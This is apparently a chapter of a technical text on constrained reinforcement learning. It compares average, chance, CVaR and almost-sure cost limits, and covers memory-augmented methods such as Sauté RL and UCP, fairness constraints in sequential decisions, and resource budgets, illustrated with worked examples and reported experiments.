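Three of the policies described earlier for the two-speed example achieve the best possible return of 13 at an expected cost of 3. The coin-toss policy chooses once, before the first step, whether to go fast for ever (with probability 0.3) or slow for ever. The step-by-step policy makes a new random choice at every step, with the same probabilities. The schedule is deterministic.

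The coin-toss policy has a cost of 10 in some runs and 0 in the others, with a standard deviation of 10 × √(0.3 × 0.7), or about 4.6. Under the step-by-step policy, step t adds 0.21 × 0.81^t to the variance. These terms add up to 0.21/0.19, so the standard deviation is about 1.05. The schedule has a cost of exactly 3 in every run.

All three policies have the same occupancy measure, so any set of limits on expected per-step scores permits either all three or none of them.

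*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives an undiscounted example. Going left earns 1 unit of reward, does 1 unit of damage and leaves the agent where it was. Going right ends the run. If the expected damage may be at most 5, the best stationary policy goes left with probability 5/6 on each step. A sixth of its runs end with no damage, a third end with more than 5 units, and 13% with more than 10. If the limit of 5 must hold in every run, the agent goes left five times and then right, which earns the same average reward of 5.

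In a second version, going left does damage only 60% of the time. An agent that counts the damage can keep going left until the total reaches 5 units. It earns at least 5 in every run and about 8.3 on average. The best stationary policy under the average limit also earns about 8.3 on average, but it earns nothing in 11% of runs.

### Stricter limits

Let Z be the total cost of a single run. A chance constraint limits the probability that Z exceeds d:

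P(Z > d) ≤ δ.

*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) uses this form for discounted costs. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, leave costs undiscounted in their chance constraint because a later threat to safety often matters as much as an immediate one. They also study the conditional value at risk (CVaR),

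CVaR_α(Z) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(0, Z − ν)]/(1 − α) }.

At α = 0.9, this is the average cost of the worst 10% of runs. The best ν is the value at risk, the cost that 90% of runs do not exceed.

An almost-sure limit requires Z ≤ d with probability one. A fourth option is to limit the expected value of u(Z), where u is a utility function applied to the run's total return Z. For example, u(Z) = max(0, Z − d) measures only the excess over d.

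| Cost in the two-speed example | Coin toss | Step by step | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Probability of exceeding 3 | 30% | about 48% | 0% |
| Average of the worst 10% of runs | 10 | about 4.9 | 3 |
| Within 3 with probability one | No | No | Yes |
| Average excess over 3 | 2.1 | about 0.42 | 0 |

Under the chance constraint, the step-by-step policy ranks below the coin-toss policy because it exceeds the limit more often. But it usually does so by a small amount, while the coin-toss policy overshoots by 7. With a threshold of 6, the order reverses, because the coin-toss policy still exceeds it in 30% of runs and the step-by-step policy does so in fewer than 1%.

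A chance constraint also gives the agent no reason to avoid further cost once a run has exceeded the limit. Suppose at most 10% of runs may have a cost above 3. The best policy begins with three fast steps, as the schedule does. With probability 0.1, it then goes fast for the rest of the run, and otherwise it keeps to the schedule. The expected cost is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, above the original average limit. A designer who wants to use a chance constraint to tighten an average limit therefore has to keep both.

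CVaR does not have this problem. The average cost of the worst 10% of runs is at least as high as the average cost of all runs, so limiting CVaR to 3 also limits the average to 3. In the two-speed example, under this limit, a policy can earn 13 only if its cost is exactly 3 in every run.

Limiting the average excess to 0 is the same as imposing an almost-sure limit, because an excess is never negative. With a small positive allowance, some runs may exceed the limit, but large excesses use up more of the allowance than small ones.

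Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, propose an intermediate requirement. After every history the agent can reach, the expected discounted cost from then on must stay within a bound that depends on the current state. With a bound of 3 in the two-speed example, this excludes the coin-toss policy, because once the toss has committed the agent to going fast for ever, its expected further cost is 10. The other two policies meet the requirement. The requirement does not count costs already incurred, so a run under the step-by-step policy can still cost more than 3 in total.

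*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) applies CVaR to single steps, limiting the average cost over the worst share of discounted time instead of the worst share of runs. This suits a requirement such as a speed limit, where the fastest moments matter. But this average depends only on the occupancy measure, so it cannot distinguish the three policies. In all of them, the worst 10% of discounted time has a cost of 1 per step.

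The per-step form is easier to optimise. For a fixed ν, it is an ordinary CMDP with altered scores, and the duality gap is zero under Slater's condition. It is not known whether the gap is always zero when the algorithm must also choose ν. In four navigation tasks, Lee and colleagues report zero cost over the last ten test runs. That is a small sample, since a policy that fails in a quarter of its runs would still complete ten without failing about 6% of the time. In the button-pressing task, the return also fell from 24.3 without a constraint to 2.6 with one.

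*Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) notes that the term "chance-constrained MDP" has a second meaning. In *A dynamical neural network approach for distributionally robust chance constrained Markov decision process* (Xia, Liu and Chen, 2023), for example, the probability is over uncertain reward values. Each return is still an average over runs, so the constraint would again not distinguish the three policies.

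### Why these limits need memory

Suppose the two-speed agent must keep its cost within 3 in every run. If a stationary policy goes fast with any probability p above 0, the first four steps are all fast with probability p⁴, and those steps alone cost 3.44. The only feasible stationary policy is therefore "always slow", which earns 10, while the schedule earns 13.

Under an average limit, past costs add the same amount to every option, so they do not change which option is best. With a utility such as max(0, Z − d), past costs do affect the choice, and an agent that has used 2.9 of its 3 units should choose differently from one that has used none. Moghimi and Ávila Pires recount that policies based on the current state alone are enough only for linear and exponential utilities. An exponential works because e^(x+y) = e^x e^y, so past costs multiply the value of every option by the same factor.

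The remedy is to add the accumulated cost, or what remains of the limit, to the state. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, use a variable z that starts at d and follows

z_{t+1} = (z_t − C(s_t, a_t))/γ.

Dividing by γ converts the remainder to its value at the next step, so the same rule applies at every step. In the two-speed example, z starts at 3 and three fast steps reduce it to about 0.40. A fourth would make it negative. If the agent goes slow instead, z grows by a ninth per step and passes 1 at step 12, when a fast step fits again. The rule "go fast whenever z is at least 1" reproduces the whole schedule, so the schedule is a stationary, deterministic policy once the state includes z.

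Some limits still require randomness after this change, as the chance-constrained policy above shows. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) adds accumulated costs to the state and proves that, if any policy is feasible, there is an optimal policy that depends only on the enlarged state, though it may randomise.

With the enlarged state, these limits also fit the general form. Suppose z now stands for the accumulated cost and each step receives the score u(z_{t+1}) − u(z_t). When the scores are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, as in Yu and colleagues' method. Over an undiscounted run of fixed length, a limit on an expected utility of the return is therefore an ordinary limit on an expected sum of per-step scores.

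But memory can make the problem much larger. In the two-speed example, the agent can have reached any of 1,024 totals after ten steps. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which requires the accumulated cost to stay within the limit at every moment, proves that computing any non-trivial approximately optimal policy is NP-hard. Rounding the accumulated costs makes the problem manageable under mild conditions on their size. The resulting policy earns at least the optimal reward but may exceed the limit by a small chosen margin.

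Checking which actions are safe can be much easier than finding the best policy. For each state and action, Castellano and colleagues calculate the smallest remaining allowance that still lets the agent guarantee it will stay within its limit. The calculation depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. With 100 states, four actions and no possible outcome rarer than 1%, about 1,430 samples per state-action pair are enough for 95% confidence. The weakness is that a one-in-a-billion outcome counts as much as a likely one.

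### Sauté RL

Sootla and colleagues turn the problem with an almost-sure limit into one without constraints. The agent observes z and receives a large fixed penalty n in place of its usual score whenever z is negative. For any finite n, the best policy depends only on the state and z. As n grows, the optimal value approaches that of the problem with an infinite penalty, which enforces the limit with probability one. Any standard algorithm can train on the modified environment.

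Each method was trained with five seeds, and each policy was tested on 100 runs. In a task where the agent must swing a pendulum upright, the modified algorithms stayed within the limit in every run, while CPO and the Lagrangian methods exceeded it in some runs.

Their experiment with a double pendulum shows that the problem can arise without a random environment. CPO and a Lagrangian method learned to prioritise the task from some starting positions and safety from others. The starting position took the place of the coin toss, and the average cost still met the limit.

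Removing z from the state in this task brought costs well below the limit and hurt task performance. The agent could no longer observe how much of its cost budget remained, so it had to be cautious all the time. In the simple pendulum task, where all runs started from similar positions, removing z did little harm.

The guarantee does not fully hold in practice. In Safety Gym, a few runs still exceeded the limit. In the double pendulum task, very large penalties led to more violations, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems. The method also often exceeded the limit on the average in the CRAX comparison. One likely difficulty is that the penalty is the same however large the excess, so a failed run gives the agent little information about how to improve.

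### Penalising only the excess

Moghimi and Ávila Pires use a penalty that grows with the excess. They maximise expected reward subject to

E[max(0, Z − b)] ≤ 0,

where Z is the undiscounted cost of a run and b is its limit. Their algorithm, utility-constrained policies (UCP), extends soft actor-critic, a standard method that adds a bonus for randomness. It works as follows:

1. At the start of each training run, the algorithm draws b at random between 0 and 30 and sets a memory variable z to −b.
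2. Each step adds its cost to z, which becomes positive when the run exceeds its limit. The policy receives z as an input.
3. A critic predicts the distribution of the cost still to come, as 100 evenly spaced quantiles.
4. The policy update increases the predicted reward minus λ times the predicted excess, which is the average of max(0, z + Y) over the quantiles Y.
5. The price update raises λ when the average excess in recent runs is above a tiny tolerance ε, and lowers it otherwise. Each of 31 possible limits has its own price.

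UCP differs from an average limit at the fourth step. Suppose a run has 5 units left and the remaining cost is equally likely to be 0 or 10. The expected cost is 5, which just meets an average limit, but UCP penalises the plan because the expected excess over the remaining 5 units is 2.5.

The tolerance ε is necessary because an excess can never be below zero. Without it, Slater's condition fails, and the Lagrange multiplier can rise but never fall. With a limit of 0 on CarGoal1, where a simulated car has to reach a series of goals while avoiding hazards, the return was 13.3 without a tolerance and 26.2 with ε set to one millionth.

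Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested UCP on 22 Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and 1,000 test runs per seed. It kept the average cost within 25 throughout. It matched or beat the existing methods in all six speed-limit tasks and beat them by a wide margin in all 16 navigation tasks.

The new constraint cannot take all the credit for these returns. The researchers also trained versions of UCP with some parts removed. On CarGoal1 with a limit of 25, they found the following:

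| Constraint and training | Return | Average cost | Runs over 25 | Average cost of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess, random limits (UCP) | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Average, random limits | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Excess, one fixed limit | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Average, one fixed limit | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Average, no memory | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |

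The version in the last row, which has neither memory nor the new constraint, earned more than UCP and more than 29.1, the best earlier result that Moghimi and Ávila Pires cite. Much of the lead over older methods on this task must therefore come from other features, such as the critics that predict whole distributions.

The first two rows are the best test of the constraint because they differ only in that respect. With a limit on the average, the policy met the requirement, averaging 24.4 against a limit of 25, but more than a third of its runs exceeded the limit. Penalising only the excess cut that share to 9.4% and reduced the return by just 2%. The average excess per run, which is the share of runs over the limit times their average overshoot, fell from about 7.6 to 0.6.

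A designer who can choose any version gives up more return by choosing UCP. The best policy with an average limit earned 36.8, and UCP earned nearly 10% less. In PointGoal2, a harder task with a simpler robot, UCP earned 10.2 compared with 15.9, a loss of about 36%. UCP also failed to meet its own requirement, which allows no excess over the limit. Training for one fixed limit came much closer to meeting it on CarGoal1, but that method needs a separate policy for every limit.

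The size of a violation matters as well as its frequency. On the PointCircle2 task, UCP and the version with an average constraint and one fixed limit each exceeded a cost of 25 in 0.2% of runs, so a chance constraint at that threshold would not distinguish them. The average cost of those runs was 26 for UCP and 300 for the other version, though each average comes from only about ten runs.

### Separate limits for separate harms

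Safety Gymnasium adds different kinds of harm into a single cost. In CarGoal2, that cost covers time in hazards, contact with vases and movement of vases. Moghimi and Ávila Pires also trained a version of UCP with a separate memory variable, critic and penalty weight for each kind of harm.

With all three limits at 0, the car's return was −0.3. Raising only the hazard limit to 25 increased the return to 2.4, and raising only the limit on vase movement increased it to 6.6. Raising both increased it to 13.3, a larger gain than the two separate gains combined. One likely reason is that a route through a hazard saves little time if the car still has to avoid every vase.

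With a limit of 15 on each harm, the car earned a return of 14.2 with a total harm of 12.5. The version with a single limit of 25 on the total earned a return of 12.5 with a total harm of 17.2. Separate limits can therefore help the agent learn, as well as expressing the designer's priorities. But they were not strict guarantees, since total harm still averaged 4.3 when every limit was 0.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires name the lack of theory as a key limitation. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) provides a foundation for part of the method. For a fixed Lagrange multiplier, dynamic programming can optimise the combined objective if the state includes a discounted memory variable. But UCP's memory is undiscounted, and nobody has proved that its policy and multiplier updates together reach an optimal policy.

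The discounted version performed much worse in the experiments. Moghimi and Ávila Pires offer one possible explanation, which is that dividing by γ at every step inflates early costs. At γ = 0.99, a cost on the first step grows about 23,000-fold over 1,000 steps, so the agent has to learn from a very wide range of values.

### When an average is the right requirement

An average limit is appropriate when runs share a budget, as with the earlier thousand rovers and their single repair fund. If the rovers follow the coin-toss policy with independent coins, the average cost per rover has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the operator can plan for a cost close to 3 each. Forcing every rover to stay within 3 would protect nobody and could reduce the return in a more complex environment.

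If the rovers are not independent and all go fast on the same sunny days, their costs rise together and the standard deviation stays at 4.6. The fund then needs a limit on the fleet's total cost, which again depends on more than an average.

For a limit on average cost to be suitable, harm also has to grow in proportion to cost. Ten minutes of wear on a tyre may do ten times the damage of one minute, but a patient who receives ten doses of a drug at once may die. If harm grows faster than cost within a run, the designer has to apply a utility function to the run's total cost and give the agent a memory of the cost so far, so that it can act on it.

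For a single catastrophic event, the limit on failure probability described earlier is both an average limit and a chance constraint. It is often the strictest realistic limit. If every available action carries some risk of failure, no policy can satisfy an almost-sure limit of zero failures, so the designer has to decide how much risk to accept.

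## Fairness requirements

Fairness concerns how costs and benefits fall on different people, which an average over everyone can hide. The tests of PCPO, an algorithm that projects each policy back onto its limits, included two traffic tasks that Yang and colleagues describe as having fairness constraints. In the first, the agent controls the traffic lights on a grid of roads and is rewarded for the volume of traffic that gets through, but no light may stay red for more than 7 seconds in a row. In the second, it controls self-driving cars where traffic merges, and nearby human-driven cars may be slow for at most 10 seconds. Over five runs per task, PCPO had 85% less constraint violation than CPO with the traffic lights and about 82% less at the merge.

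These limits promote fairness in one sense, by guaranteeing drivers a minimum level of service. A controller that maximises traffic flow could otherwise keep a quiet side street on red indefinitely, because few cars wait there. The 7-second limit protects drivers on that street, and the 10-second limit stops the self-driving fleet from clearing the merge by delaying human drivers. Neither limit compares one group with another, so the self-driving cars may still get through much faster than everyone else. The constraint also applies only to the total number of violations. Yang and colleagues set the maximum to 0, which rules out violations anywhere, but if it were 5, all five could fall on the same side street.

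The traffic-light results show little about how much fairness requirements reduce return. A standard algorithm that ignored the limit violated it less than one version of PCPO did. Yang and colleagues traced this to a poor approximation of the matrix inverse in the projection, and found fewer violations when they raised the number of iterations from 10 to 20.

### Gaps between groups of fixed size

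A comparison between groups fits the general form if the policy cannot change the groups' shares of the population. Suppose each run follows one loan applicant, who belongs throughout to group A (with probability q_A) or group B (with probability q_B). Let u(s, a) be the applicant's benefit, such as 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal, and let 1[A] equal 1 for members of A and 0 for everyone else. The utility function is

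g(s, a) = u(s, a) · (1[A]/q_A − 1[B]/q_B).

A fairness requirement can be written as a limit on the expected return J_g of a per-step score g, where J_g is group A's average benefit minus group B's. Two linear constraints, J_g ≥ −ε and −J_g ≥ −ε, keep the gap within ε. For example, if each step is one loan application and 75% of applicants belong to A, a loan to a member of A scores 1/0.75 = 4/3 and a loan to a member of B scores −1/0.25 = −4. When 50% of A's applicants and 30% of B's receive loans, the average score per step is 0.75 × 0.5 × 4/3 − 0.25 × 0.3 × 4 = 0.2, which is the gap between the two rates.

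In *Fairness with Dynamics*, Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019) add this requirement, known as demographic parity, to the linear program over occupancy measures. They prove that the program finds the best fair policy in polynomial time if there are finitely many states and nobody changes group. The same method covers equality of opportunity, which compares only qualified applicants, as long as the bank's decisions cannot affect who counts as qualified.

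The benefit can also be an improvement in people's qualifications. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (Lear and Zhang, 2025) compares the average improvement in each group. The improvement from one step to the next is a per-step score, so with fixed groups a bound on the gap between these averages is linear too.

A rule that is fair for the current decision can have unfair effects later. For example, a loan that a borrower cannot repay damages their credit record. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) recounts a 2018 finding by Liu and colleagues that enforcing equal treatment at each decision can widen the disparity between groups, sometimes by more than maximising profit would.

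Wen and colleagues tested the difference in a lending simulation based on American credit scores. Each refusal makes an applicant less likely to repay future loans, perhaps because they turn to more expensive lenders. The bank must keep the gap between white applicants' loan rate and that of black, Hispanic and Asian applicants to at most 0.10.

| Lending policy | Bank's return | Gap in loan rates |
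|---|---|---|
| Ignores race, no fairness constraint | 10.43 | 0.42 |
| Constraint that ignores the effects of decisions on applicants | 10.41 | 0.14 |
| Constraint that includes those effects | 10.40 | 0.10 |
| Same chance of a loan for everyone | 10.00 | 0 |

The policy that ignored race had by far the largest gap. The static constraint removed most of it but still broke the limit. Taking the effects into account reduced the bank's return by only 0.3% compared with no constraint. For equality of opportunity, the static constraint came closer, with a gap of 0.11, and the return was the same to two decimal places with or without a constraint. But Wen and colleagues chose by hand the numbers that govern how refusals harm applicants, so the experiment shows that the effect is possible but doesn't measure its size in real lending.

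### Floors and the worst-off group

A gap constraint has an obvious weakness, which is that a bank can satisfy it by lending to nobody. A floor avoids this. To accept at least 80% of group A, the designer can use the utility function

g(s, a) = 1[A] · (1[accept] − 0.8), with threshold 0.

Accepting an applicant from A adds 0.2 and rejecting one subtracts 0.8, so the bank has to accept at least four applicants from A for each one it rejects.

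This works even if the policy changes how many members of A apply. If S is the expected number of acceptances from A and D the expected number of applications from A, S/D ≥ 0.8 can be written as S − 0.8D ≥ 0, and both S and D are linear in the occupancies. However, a bank that drives away every member of A also satisfies this floor, because S and D are then both zero. A second floor on the number of applications from A, with the utility function 1[A], prevents this.

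A designer who does not know how high to set the floor can maximise the return of the worst-off group. This takes one auxiliary variable, t:

maximise t, subject to J_k ≥ t for every group k.

The problem is still a linear program when the goal is to maximise the return of the worst-off group. In *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025) argue for this goal over equal returns. If some policy gives every group a return of 5, a policy that maximises the lowest return gives every group at least 5, and some groups may get more.

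Eaton and colleagues are mainly concerned with overlapping groups. A policy can treat each race fairly and each gender fairly but still neglect women of one race. With 20 yes-or-no attributes there are over a million combinations, too many to give each its own weight. They instead alternate between finding the group whose constraint the policy violates most and training the policy on a reward that gives that group extra weight. They prove that versions of this method are efficient in small state spaces, and in large ones if the groups have a suitable structure, as combinations of attributes do. Their experiment uses a simpler version, which provably converges, but possibly very slowly.

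In that experiment, an agent moved around a network whose nodes belonged to three groups, with rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per step. Without constraints, it went to a node worth 0.3 and stayed there. Eaton and colleagues required each group to receive at least 0.04 per step on average, and the learned policy met this minimum after a few iterations. If we ignore travel between nodes, the agent has to spend 40% of its time in the first group and 20% in the second, which lowers the total reward per step from 0.3 to 0.2. The highest minimum that all three groups can reach is about 0.055, for a total of 0.16.

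The middle group had only one node, so the agent had to spend a fifth of its time there. A floor on a group's total return favours the members of small groups. A designer who cares about individuals should divide each group's return by its size, or set a separate threshold for each group.

### When decisions change who applies

Equal rates are harder to express when the policy affects how many people from each group apply. *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that makes two rounds of decisions.

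| Loans approved | Blue group | Red group |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 0 of 1 | 0 of 100 |
| Second round | 100 of 100 | 1 of 1 |
| Both rounds | 100 of 101 | 1 of 101 |

The groups have equal approval rates in each round, so a measure that adds up the gaps round by round finds no bias. Yet nearly every blue applicant got a loan and nearly every red applicant did not. Xu and colleagues therefore add up approvals and applications over the whole run before dividing one by the other. They require

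|S_A/D_A − S_B/D_B| ≤ δ,

where S is a group's expected discounted number of approvals and D its expected discounted number of applications.

All four quantities are linear in the occupancies, but the difference between the two ratios is not. Suppose one policy approves 50 of 100 applicants from each group. A second policy leads fewer members of B to apply, and approves 90 of 100 applicants from A and 18 of 20 from B. Each policy approves both groups at the same rate, 50% under the first and 90% under the second. If the bank uses each policy in half of all runs, it approves 140 of every 200 applicants from A, or 70%, but only 68 of every 120 from B, or 57%. A mixture of two fair policies can therefore be unfair, which means that the fair occupancies do not form a convex set, and neither the linear program nor the proof of a zero duality gap applies.

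In a small problem with known transition probabilities, the designer can avoid this difficulty by picking a rate c and requiring both groups' rates to lie between c and c + δ. This takes four linear constraints of the same kind as the 80% floor. Every policy with a gap of at most δ satisfies them for some c, so the designer can solve the linear program for many values of c and keep the best result. For a neural network, though, each value of c could need a full training run.

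Xu and colleagues use gradients instead. Their algorithm subtracts α times the squared gap from the return. By the quotient rule, one more approval raises a group's rate, S/D, by about 1/D, and one more application lowers it by about S/D². The algorithm estimates S and D from recent runs and uses these two effects as weights on approvals and applications, so an ordinary policy-gradient method can optimise the policy. It isn't guaranteed to find the best policy, and the designer has to choose α by trial.

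They tested the method in three simulations. In the lending task, a group's credit scores rose whenever one of its members repaid a loan, and one group started with lower scores. Among applicants who would repay, the gap in approval rates between groups was 0.02, 87.5% lower than for an algorithm that ignored fairness and over 75% lower than for two other fairness methods. In a vaccination task, the gap was 0.01 with no loss of reward. In the third task, the agent divided 30 units of attention among five sites to discover incidents, and the new method had the smallest gap and the highest reward. Fairness therefore does not always reduce reward, at least compared with an imperfect learning algorithm.

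Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio leaves out the size of D, and they suggest adding a term to the objective to control it. In the vaccination task, D is the number of new infections, so a policy could equalise the ratios while letting infections rise.

People may also change their behaviour in response to the policy as a whole, for example by learning which details on a form the bank rewards. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) points out that most work on fairness in MDPs assumes fixed transition probabilities. If those probabilities depend on the policy, the flow equations become nonlinear, and even the simple gap constraint may do so too.

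### What convex constraints recover

Many other fairness measures are nonlinear but fit a wider form, in which the designer maximises a concave function of the occupancies under convex constraints. *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Constraint Violations* (2021) notes that many fairness objectives used in practice are concave. One is the sum of the logarithms of the groups' returns. Under this measure, returns of 9 and 2 score higher than returns of 10 and 1, although both pairs total 11.

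Constraints can be convex too. Jain's fairness index measures how evenly n workers share a load:

(w_1 + … + w_n)² / (n(w_1² + … + w_n²)).

Jain's fairness index, (Σw_i)² / (n Σw_i²), equals 1 when the workloads w_i of the n workers are equal and 1/n when one worker does everything. For workloads of 3 and 1, it is 16/20 = 0.8. *AdaFair-MARL* (2025) proves that the workloads with an index at or above a given floor form a convex set. Expected workloads are linear in the occupancies, so a floor on their index is a convex constraint on the occupancies.

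*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that the duality gap remains zero in this wider form under Slater's condition. By tightening the constraints slightly, its algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best, with no violation, from about 1/ε² samples. The best earlier method with no violation needed about 1/ε⁵ samples, even for linear constraints. Unlike that method, however, the new algorithm requires a simulator that can start from any state and action.

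The usual algorithms for large problems need a reward for each step. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, construct one from the slope of the function at the current occupancies. For the sum of logarithms, this slope gives each group a weight of one divided by its current return. If two groups have returns of 10 and 1, an extra unit of return for the worse-off group counts ten times as much. The algorithm recalculates the weights as the policy changes. Wolf and colleagues prove that its final policy is nearly optimal and nearly feasible, whereas the earlier guarantee for such policies covered only the average over training. Their theory and experiments concern exploration under constraints, so they do not establish how well the method works on fairness tasks.

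The wider form does not recover equal rates in a changing population, because the fair occupancies there do not form a convex set.

### Outcomes that the lender never sees

Even a fairness requirement that can be written as a limit on an expected return is useless if the agent cannot measure it. For example, a bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that equality among accepted applicants does not ensure equality among all applicants. Checking equality of opportunity among accepted applicants alone cannot detect unfairness, because their acceptance rate is 100% in every group.

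The bank can fill in the missing outcomes with predictions, but prediction errors may hide a real gap between groups. Suppose it rejects half of group A and overestimates those applicants' repayment rate by 10 percentage points, while its predictions for group B are accurate. Group A's overall repayment rate then looks 5 points higher than it is. If A's true rate is 5 points below B's, the measured gap is zero.

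Valdrighi and colleagues limit both the measured gap in repayment rates and the difference in prediction bias to ω/2, so that the true gap stays within ω. They estimate the bias from past borrowers, giving more weight to those who resemble rejected applicants. In partly synthetic simulations, their algorithm achieved fairness and reward comparable to an agent that could see every outcome.

### Whether a lottery is fair

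Constrained problems often have only randomised solutions, so a bank may lend to one applicant and refuse another with an identical record. Wen and colleagues give an example in which equality between groups requires randomisation. Members of the majority receive an average benefit of 0.5 whatever the decision-maker does, while members of the minority receive either 0 or 1, depending on the decision. No deterministic policy makes the groups equal, but tossing a fair coin for each member of the minority does.

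Randomising gives people in the same state the same chance, which is a persuasive defence of it when goods are scarce. If there are too few vaccine doses for everyone with an equal claim, someone has to go without, and a lottery is no more arbitrary than order of arrival. This defence does not justify the coin toss in this example, because the decision-maker could give every member of the minority a benefit of 1 without taking anything from the majority, and tosses the coin only to lower the minority's average to 0.5. The fault lies in requiring equality, since maximising the worst-off group's return would permit the better outcome.

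Randomising also has a practical use while the agent is learning. Valdrighi and colleagues cite a finding by Kilbertus and colleagues (2020) that lenders who see only their borrowers' outcomes have to make some decisions at random to avoid making bias worse. A bank that always refuses a certain kind of applicant never learns whether they would have repaid. The bank has less reason to randomise once it has enough data.

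Neither reply applies to a policy that uses group membership to set the odds. Under such a policy, two applicants with the same record but from different groups may have different chances. Replacing the lottery with a fixed cut-off for each group would not remove that difference.

Fairness also depends on how often the agent draws a policy at random. Eaton and colleagues' method produces a mixture of policies, and if a city draws one of them and applies it to everybody, a group that fares badly under that policy gets no compensation. To address this, they count each policy's shortfalls but not its surpluses.

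A single policy can also favour one group by chance in a given run. *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023) scores a simulated lender at every step by the absolute difference between the numbers of loans two groups have received so far. A lender that tosses one coin and then serves only the winning group gives both groups the same expected number of loans, but it scores badly in every run. To do well, the lender has to remember how many loans each group has received.

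## Resource budgets

Limits on money, energy, time, bandwidth or computation are easier to write as cost functions than limits on harm or unfairness, because resources are already measured in units. The cost C(s, a) is the amount the agent uses in one step, such as joules for a robot, 1 per step for a task with a deadline, or cents for a request to a language model. An agent can have several budgets at once. For example, *CLAUSE* (2025) uses separate Lagrange multipliers for graph edges, latency and tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) to train agents that search a knowledge graph.

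The choice of unit still matters, because agents economise on whatever the designer counts. In *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, Rajput and Vogelstein (2026) limited how many clarifying questions a coding agent could ask. They counted each question separately, so the agent could not get round the limit by packing several into one message. In one experiment in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) limited the number of steps. Their agents made more calls to other software per step when the budget was smaller, about 1.9 with a budget of 10 steps compared with about 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. Making more calls per step is a good solution if steps are scarce, but not if every call costs money.

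### Four kinds of budget

| Budget | Example | Can a limit on an expected return state it? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total per run | An average of 2,000 tokens per answer | Exactly, without discounting |
| Long-run average rate | A transmitter's average power | Exactly, if the return is a long-run average |
| Hard cap on each run | The battery of a drone in flight | Not in general |
| Pool shared by many runs or agents | A company's monthly spending on AI agents | Approximately, if there are many independent runs |

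Discounting is a poor fit for most resources, just as it is for a battery. However, a discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ approximates a long-run average if γ is close enough to 1 that the system settles into its long-run behaviour before the discount weights become small.

We can infer little about single runs from an average limit, as the coin-toss policy showed. If the average is d, we know only that at most a share d/B of runs use B or more. To guarantee from this bound that 99% of answers stay below 2,000 tokens, the designer would have to set the average limit at 20 tokens. To stay under a cap on every run, the agent therefore needs to know how much of its budget is left. *Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mentions a milder requirement, that each member of a family phone plan may exceed their share of the data only a limited number of times.

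For a shared pool, such as the rovers' repair fund, the approximation improves as the number of runs grows. Suppose each run uses 2,000 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 2,000. The total for 100 independent runs has a standard deviation of 10% of its mean, and for 10,000 runs it is 1%. If the average limit equals each run's share of the pool, the agents will overspend about half the time. With 10,000 runs, setting the limit 2% lower reduces this risk to about 2%, but with 100 runs the designer would have to set it 20% lower. These figures don't hold if the runs share a cause of overspending, as when all the rovers go fast on the same sunny days.

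### A queue with a power limit

Many early applications of CMDPs were in communication networks, and a small queue shows why. In each time slot, two packets arrive with probability ½ and otherwise none, so one arrives per slot on average. Sending k packets in one slot takes 2^k − 1 units of power, so one packet takes 1 unit and two take 3. Sending packets one at a time saves power but makes some wait. The task is to minimise average delay under a limit on average power.

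Consider the rule of leaving at most m packets waiting. The transmitter sends one packet per slot if it has any, and two if sending one would leave more than m. The number left waiting moves up or down by one with equal probability, or stays put at either end of its range, so in the long run every number from 0 to m is equally likely. Power use is 1 in almost every slot. It is 0 when nothing is waiting and nothing arrives, and 3 when m packets are waiting and two more arrive. Each of these events has probability 1/(2(m + 1)), so the average power is

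1 + 1/(2(m + 1)).

The average delay is m/2 slots, because with one arrival per slot the average delay equals the average number waiting.

| Most packets left waiting | Average power | Average delay (slots) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 1 |
| 9 | 1.05 | 4.5 |

Suppose average power is limited to 1.4. Never leaving a packet waiting exceeds this limit, while leaving up to one waiting uses less. The best policy randomises in one state, when two packets arrive and none is waiting. The transmitter then sends both with probability 0.75 and otherwise sends one. This makes average power exactly 1.4 and average delay 0.2 slots.

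At this limit, an extra 0.1 units of power would reduce the delay by 0.2 slots. Between 1.17 and 1.25, the same increase would reduce it by 0.6 slots. As the limit approaches 1, the delay grows without bound. A limit on average power works for controlling an electricity bill, but it would not satisfy a regulator who caps peak power, since the transmitter still uses 3 units in some slots.

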